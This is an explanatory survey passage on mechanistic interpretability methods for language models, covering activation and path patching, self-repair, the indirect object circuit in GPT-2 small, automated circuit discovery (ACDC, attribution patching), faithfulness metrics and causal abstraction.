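The choice of metric also affects which components are detected. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. After the replacement, the probability of that name was only 0.03, so a patch could reduce it by no more than that, and the probability metric missed one of the two heads. When unrelated names replaced all the names in the sentence, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric missed both heads. The logit difference can fall below zero, and it detected both heads under both replacements.

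These choices affect Meng and colleagues' conclusion about the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the MLP effects at that token with those at the middle subject tokens. When they replaced the subject, the effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under noise when measured by logit difference. Restoring neighbouring layers together also inflated the peak, to between 1.4 and 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. The tracing results therefore support a role for a group of MLP layers in the first half of the model more strongly than a role for any particular layer or token.

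The results also depend on which word is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that such choices are part of the evidence for any interpretation. A component's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which corruption and metric produced it.

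### Self-repair

A further difficulty is that removing a component changes what later parts of the model compute. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters: the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction, and the total change in that logit after replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct contribution. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break later layers.

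To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured every later layer's direct contribution. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more, while the others barely changed. Late MLPs, which often lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. Some researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused this backup behaviour. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

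Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. On average, it offset only part of the lost contribution, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

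Part of it needs no backup component at all. The layer normalisation before the unembedding divides the final vector by a scale that depends on its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the original logit is 15 and the scale falls enough to enlarge everything by 2%. The change in the logit is then

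0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.21,

which is less than half of the 0.5 that the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, although they consider the figure a rough guide. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

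This weakens claims about necessity. As with amnesic probing, an ablation that barely changes the output doesn't show that the model wasn't using the component. Also measuring the component's direct contribution to the output can reveal that the model relied on it until other parts of the model compensated, at least if the component acts on the output directly. A large drop is stronger evidence that the model used the component, because it shows that the model could not fully compensate, although part of the drop may be a response to the unusual replacement value.

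Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair invalidates the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can usually still find them even when ablation greatly underestimates their effect, but they may wrongly include or exclude borderline components. Rushing and Nanda also have the impression, which they haven't tested systematically, that self-repair doesn't affect previous-token and induction heads. If so, ablations of induction heads are easier to interpret than most.

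### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts which layer is best to edit for an individual fact. If tracing shows that a model stores one fact around layer 5 and another around layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

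They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Tracing effects for many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine different layers and measured success as the rise in the probability p of the new, false answer, relative to the largest possible rise:

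(p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

The average editing score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers there was almost no relationship. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

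When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect poor results at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also ran tests that avoid this problem, using four other kinds of edit: making the model give the answer it gave under noise, erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject. They tested each with four editing methods. In some of these 16 combinations, the choice of layer explained less than a third of the variance, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came from forcing the true answer despite noise, which is the task most like causal tracing and has little practical use.

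The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, for other measures of success and for a method that sets representations to zero instead of restoring them. This is strong evidence that tracing does not help choose which layer to edit, at least for simple facts in models of this size. But it does not contradict everything in the earlier study. On average, ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens, and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal what MLPs do there.

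Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer may override what several others supply. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. But they find this puzzling, because earlier work showed that rearranging a transformer's layers damages it badly, which implies that it matters where information enters the stream.

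Meng and colleagues had cited other work that reached the opposite conclusion, and had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. That conjecture fits the later results, but it undermines their use of editing to confirm where a fact is stored. If a new fact can go into any of a dozen layers, a successful edit at one of them is no evidence that the old fact was there. The same problem affects the many other studies that have checked a claim about location by editing the component.

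Researchers choosing where to edit a model can test the candidate locations directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, cites Hase and colleagues' finding as a reason to measure editing success layer by layer. For explaining how a model works, Hu and colleagues recommend a more demanding test than showing that an intervention has an effect. They say researchers should state what operation a component performs, then predict which later quantities will change when they disturb it and which will stay the same. For example, if an MLP recalls a landmark's city, corrupting its output should change the model's answer about the city but not its answer about the landmark's height.

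## Finding circuits, first by hand and then by algorithm

Activation patching gives each component a score, but the scores don't show how the components work together. Two heads may both matter because one supplies the other with information, or because each affects the output separately. To describe a circuit, researchers also have to test the connections between components. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers with 12 heads each, but about 32,000 connections between its heads and MLPs. In 2022 researchers traced one behaviour of this model by hand, and from 2023 others developed algorithms that test every connection or estimate its effect.

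### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, while path patching changes it for only one chosen component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace connections between attention heads. For example, the method can test whether head A in layer 3 affects the output through head B in layer 8, using four runs of the model.

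1. The model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves those activations too.
3. The model processes the clean prompt again, with A set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value. The researcher records the input that B would receive, such as its query.
4. The model processes the clean prompt a last time, with B's input set to the recorded value. Everything after B runs normally.

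The change in the logit difference in the last run measures A's effect through its connection to B. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks indirect paths through them, such as from A to a head in layer 5 and then to B. The MLPs still respond to the change in A, so a "direct" connection in this method includes any effect that passes through MLPs.

The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case path patching finds the heads that affect the logits without going through another head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any number of paths, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

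### The indirect object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find the answer is to discard the name that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, which they generated from templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers also made corrupted sentences in which all three names were different.

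They started at the logits and worked backwards. Path patching found three heads that raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. The three helpful heads are the name-copying heads that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare types of corruption. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers, then patched connections into the name movers' queries to find the heads that direct their attention. Repeating this for each new group gave 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order in which they act, with layers numbered from 0.

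| Class | Heads | Layers | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | At "went", copy information about the "John" just before it |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | 7, 8 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
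| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentence had unrelated names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing both kinds of information gave −3.16. The results fit the formula

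logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 for correct information and −1 for reversed information, and the name variable is 0 for unrelated names. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving those heads' outputs the wrong positions caused at least 88% of the drop that came from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names caused less than 8% of it.

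Induction heads have an unexpected role in this circuit. Elhage and colleagues described them as predicting that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before, but here their output gives later heads the position where a name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads do this.

The researchers discovered the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other late heads took over the copying and the negative heads became less negative, with one even contributing positively. This was an early example of the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues later measured. The researchers defined the backup class somewhat arbitrarily, as the eight heads outside the other classes whose direct effect after the ablation was above 2%. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others divide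 their attention differently or favour "John".

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C operates normally. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over corrupted sentences from the same template, which removes information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar. They also tried replacing the outputs with zeros, but the results were noisy.

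Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. But a faithful circuit can leave out half of a mechanism. If a model has two separate groups of heads and either can produce the answer, a circuit containing only one group is perfectly faithful, although the model uses both.

Completeness is meant to catch this. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should have the same effect on the circuit as on the model, so

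|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two groups, let K be the group in the circuit. Removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still answers correctly with the other group. Researchers can't try every K when a circuit has 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole classes gave small gaps. A search that added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and the sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

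Minimality requires that, for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v after K has been removed substantially changes the circuit's score. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head and 1% is a small effect.

Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit from the name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It had half as many heads as the larger circuit, yet its faithfulness gap from the full model was only 0.1. It did much worse on the completeness tests that used random sets or whole classes of heads, which is the main quantitative reason to prefer the larger circuit. Both circuits did about equally badly under the adversarial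 search.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence mentioning her again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John's gift, the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model gave "John" the higher logit 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their account does not cover.

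The largest omission is the MLPs, which stayed active in every test. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little damage, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore account for how attention moves information in this task, but some of the computation remains unexplained.

### Pruning the graph automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for connections. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as a head's query, key and value. Each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Because heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, every node has an edge to all the nodes in later layers.

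The algorithm compares the full model's predictions with those of the pruned graph, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token t the probability p(t) and the pruned graph gives it q(t), the divergence is

Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)).

It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, and positive otherwise. The researcher chooses a threshold τ, and the search then runs as follows.

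1. Start with every edge in the graph, and visit the nodes from the output back towards the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from later layers.
3. Replace the value on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, and measure the divergence again.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.10. Removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.13, an increase of only 0.03, so the algorithm removes that edge. Removing the next one raises it to 0.20, an increase of 0.07, so the algorithm keeps that edge. Because each test compares the graph with its previous state, many small increases can add up to a large one. The order of the tests can matter too. If either of two heads can supply the answer, the algorithm deletes the first one it tests,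 because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues report one task in which the order changed the result.

ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for this by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. Some of the rest may not matter, because the reconstruction connects every component in one group to every component in the next.

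A single run also depends on a well-chosen threshold τ, so Conmy and colleagues varied τ and measured how well ACDC separated the edges in hand-found circuits from all the others. They used the area under a curve of true positives against false positives, where 1 means perfect separation and guessing normally gives about 0.5. They joined the points on their curves pessimistically, which lowers the figures. The table compares the main version of the algorithm with one that replaces edges with zeros and one that uses each task's own metric instead of KL divergence. In the docstring task, a four-layer model has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function.

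| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros | Task metric, corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The 68-edge run gave a good result, but it comes from one threshold in an unreliable setting. The run used the task metric, which gave the worst area under the curve of any setting for that task.

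No single replacement value works best everywhere. Zeros look like a poor choice in this table, but they gave perfect results in two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, while corrupted values gave areas of only 0.68 and 0.20. Errors in the hand-found answer cannot explain this difference, because the correct circuit in a compiled model is certain.

On the indirect object task, one run of ACDC found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the negative name movers. ACDC never finds these when the metric is logit difference, because removing a head that works against the right answer counts as an improvement. It can find them with KL divergence, which penalises any change to the predictions, but only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

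Hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, because an algorithm can reproduce one without finding what the model uses. In the docstring task, ACDC produced a 34-edge circuit that closely matched the 37-edge circuit found by hand. The full model has a logit difference of 0.48, but the hand-found circuit scored −1.6 and the matching ACDC circuit −1.7, which means both rank wrong arguments above the correct one. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 edges scored 0.58. The researchers who found the original circuit had no software for testing individual edges and had only conjectured which ones were most important.

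### Estimating every effect from one gradient

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge. The search that produced the nine-head result took eight minutes, but some larger searches on GPT-2 small took hours. Testing individual neurons would take far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own run.

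Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate. Let L(a) be the chosen metric as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the clean run unchanged. Patching in the corrupted value a′ changes the metric by L(a′) − L(a). For a small change, a function is approximately a straight line, so

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a),

where the gradient ∇L(a) contains the slope of the metric with respect to each coordinate of a. Subtracting L(a) gives

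effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient.

If the clean activation is (2, 1), the corrupted one is (0, 1.5) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.4), the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.2.

Using gradients saves computation because one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, calculates the gradient at every activation. Scoring every component therefore takes only one forward pass on each prompt in a pair and one backward pass. For an edge from u to v, the change in activation is the change in u's output, and the gradient is taken at v's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by one count, so three passes replace more than 32,000 for each pair of prompts.

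Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored edges this way and kept the highest-scoring ones. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Rough estimates can still separate important edges from unimportant ones, but matching an imperfect hand-found circuit is weak evidence that they did. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone.

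### Where the straight line fails

The estimate uses the slope at the clean activation, so it can be inaccurate when the activation changes a lot, as attention weights show. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the other positions. Suppose s falls from 8 in the clean run to −2 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so the estimated change is −10 × 0.000335, or about −0.003. The head appears irrelevant although the patch redirects most of its attention.

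Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in a model with 12 billion parameters. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each corrupted query or key and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. In the example, it multiplies the true change of −0.88 by the gradient at the attention weight. Recalculating the weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

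AtP\* also corrects errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component might raise the metric by 1 directly and lower it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute values of the results. When they block the layer responsible for the −0.9, the estimate rises to 1, so the average is no longer close to zero. This requires as many backward passes as the model has layers. In two of the three worst errors that the procedure corrected, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as the total, which is consistent with cancellation.

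These fixes still produce estimates. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch first, then actually patch the top candidates. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large an effect they might have missed.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted integrated gradients, an older method for scoring inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. If z and z′ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings, the score for an edge from u to v is

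(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)),

where k runs from 1 to m and ∇ᵥ is the gradient at v's input. They used m = 5. A curve that is flat at the clean end usually has a slope somewhere along the way, so the average picks it up. This also makes KL divergence usable as the metric. The divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, its minimum, so all its gradients there are zero and ordinary EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

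They compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP throughout. The largest differences were on subject–verb agreement and on naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and many of the heads it selected had no input from the rest of the circuit. On the indirect object task, with logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while real patching exceeded 0.8.

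EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of individual edges more accurately than EAP. Its ranking agreed better with real patching than EAP's did only for roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness directly, because one missing edge can disable a circuit that otherwise overlaps heavily with the correct one.

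A more recent analysis suggests that repairing the nearest nonlinear step is often insufficient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation,

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the slope itself changes. This curvature was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore came from how the rest of the network responded.

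Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this error fell from 18% to 12% with one correction, and to 3% when they divided the patch into five steps and corrected each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 20% to 3.5%. One of Wang and colleagues' previous-token heads, which attribution patching had ranked 27th, rose to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

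The correction is less useful in other cases. On factual prompts in the Llama model, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, and in one smaller model a single correction more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large. Researchers can still use the size of the second term relative to the first to identify components with unreliable estimates, then correct or patch only those.

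*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds circuits without interventions. It records activations on many prompts and uses regression to predict the activations of later components from those of a small number of earlier ones. In a benchmark with 16 synthetic cases and the indirect object task, it recovered circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG with much less computation, which makes it practical for the very large sets of learned features described in later sections. But regression finds which activations vary together, and Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, without claiming that it gives the causal effect of each edge.

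### One behaviour, several circuits

Researchers studying indirect objects have found at least three circuits for the same behaviour in the same model: the 26 heads, the 13-head version with a smaller faithfulness gap, and the nine heads from ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues consider sufficient for the task. Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness. They expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique", but they know of no practical way to show that a circuit is complete. The best attempt so far is the adversarial search that the 26-head circuit failed.

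A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). In the docstring circuit, for example, keeping all connections between its eight heads gives a logit difference of −0.62, while keeping only the 37 proposed edges gives −1.6, so the score depends on whether the circuit is defined by heads or by edges. The value that replaces ablated activations can also matter, particularly if it is zero. Hanna and colleagues believe that averages and corrupted values would give similar results, but they did not test this. Researchers who report that a circuit recovers, say, 87% of the behaviour therefore need to state which ablation, metric and set of prompts they used.

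It also needs a point of comparison. Wang and colleagues had no statistical standard for deciding whether 87% was high enough or whether 1% was a large enough effect for a single head. In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned faithfulness and minimality into formal hypothesis tests. One could test, for example, whether a circuit preserves the behaviour better than random circuits of the same size. As a related control, Conmy and colleagues had run their search methods on networks with scrambled weights, which have no real circuit to find. Two older pruning methods still improved their scores on these networks in some settings, which suggests these methods can find circuits that don't exist.

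The prompts are another source of variation. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 study by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet that treated the output of EAP-IG as a statistical estimate. The study found that the output was unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. Other researchers have begun to develop search methods with provable guarantees of stability. Until these are practical for large models, researchers can at least repeat a search on different samples of prompts and report which edges recur.

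Some of this instability may come from the model. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for naming categories that also had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital city's country. The circuit for the capital-city task had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on naming categories. A larger circuit can include the components needed for a second task without being specific to either task.

Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. If that pattern is general, a description of the algorithm, such as "the model discards the repeated name", could be a more stable finding than any list of attention heads, and researchers would need to test the algorithm separately from the components.

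## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

Researchers can test whether a network carries out an algorithm such as "discard the repeated name" by predicting the results of patches in advance, as Hu and colleagues recommend. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a systematic way to derive such predictions from a stated algorithm. The method draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more complicated one. Here the simple model is an algorithm with named variables, and the complicated one is the network.

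### Swapping the value of one variable

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z. It might first compute S = x + y and then add z. Geiger and colleagues test hypotheses like this in three stages.

1. State the algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Match each variable to a location in the network. For example, S might correspond to a group of neurons L.
3. Patch the activation at L from one input (the source) into the run on another (the base), and compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

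For the base (1, 2, 3), the algorithm normally outputs 6. If S takes its value from the source (4, 5, 6), S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 while z stays 3, so the output should be 12. When L's value in the network is replaced in the same way, the network should also output 12 if L holds the sum of the first two digits and later layers use it as the algorithm does. An output of 6 would suggest that the network ignores L, and an output of 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 would suggest that L holds only x.

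Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. It is an ordinary activation patch, except that researchers predict the result beforehand. It can also reveal information that a network contains but doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues describe an adding network with three hidden values (x + y, x + y + z, and z), of which only the second affects the output. A probe would read x + y perfectly from the first value, but swapping that value would leave the output at 6.

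If the network matches the algorithm for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a correct abstraction of it. Trained networks rarely do this perfectly, so later work mostly reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps.

Whether a score is high depends on the task. With yes-or-no answers, many swaps shouldn't change the answer, so a network whose output doesn't depend on the chosen location can still score 0.5 or more.

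### Relations between phrases

The main experiment in 2021 used a language-inference task, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm compares matching words, then combines the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences.

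BERT, a pretrained transformer that the researchers trained further on this task, answered 88.5% of test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network, an older design. To find out whether BERT computed the relations between phrases, the researchers tested each relation separately. They took 1,000 examples, tried swaps between all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted output. They found a sizeable group in BERT for almost every relation. The recurrent network's groups were much smaller.

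Swaps also gave more specific results than probes. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after Hewitt and Liang's correction for what a probe can learn by itself. Swaps worked at only a few locations, and worked best in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase.

These results are weaker evidence for the algorithm than they may seem. The researchers selected each group of examples after seeing which swaps worked, and they tested one relation at a time, so they did not show that BERT carries out the whole algorithm on any input. BERT was also trained directly on the intermediate steps, which makes it less surprising that it represented them. Its training data included pairs of matching phrases labelled with their relations, and without these examples its accuracy fell to 54.5%. *Inducing Causal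 Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) goes further and uses the swaps themselves as a training objective, aiming to teach BERT to represent the relations fully.

### Causal scrubbing

In *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed making replacements that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, then checking whether the network still performs well. An interchange intervention instead changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

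In the addition example, S is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3). The researcher picks another input with the same value of S, such as (0, 3, 8), and copies its activation at L into the original run. If later layers use L only for x + y, the output should still be 6. The researcher also gives every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant its value from a random input. The researcher repeats this over many examples and compares the average loss with that of the intact network. A large increase means the network uses something the hypothesis left out.

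Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing detect mistakes in different ways. Suppose the hypothesis says that L holds the sum, but the network ignores L and computes the sum elsewhere. An interchange intervention at L then gives 6 instead of the predicted 12, which exposes the mistake. Scrubbing L alone would leave the output at 6, as the false hypothesis predicts. Scrubbing exposes the mistake only when it also randomises the parts that do hold the sum. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the whole explanation, including the claim that everything else is irrelevant, which swapping a single variable doesn't test.

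But uninformative hypotheses can pass causal scrubbing easily. If a researcher claims only that L depends on the exact values of all three digits, replacements can come only from identical inputs, so the network passes automatically. An average loss can also hide errors that cancel out across examples.

### Learning a rotation

The 2021 method assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can lead researchers to reject a correct algorithm. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1:

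h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8.

A positive output means "true". We hypothesize that the network holds p and q separately and then combines them. Take the base p = 0, q = 1, where the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94), and the source p = 1, q = 1, where they are (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's p with the source's should make the answer true. But if we match p to the first neuron and copy that neuron's value from the source into the base, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false.

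The algorithm is right, but its variables were matched to the wrong parts of the network. The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. If we undo the rotation, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, so the answer is true.

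Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a real network. Let R be the rotation matrix, and let P keep the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and set the others to zero. The swap is

h_new = R⁻¹ [(I − P) R h_base + P R h_source],

where I is the identity. If the variable occupies a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, this becomes

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

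Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

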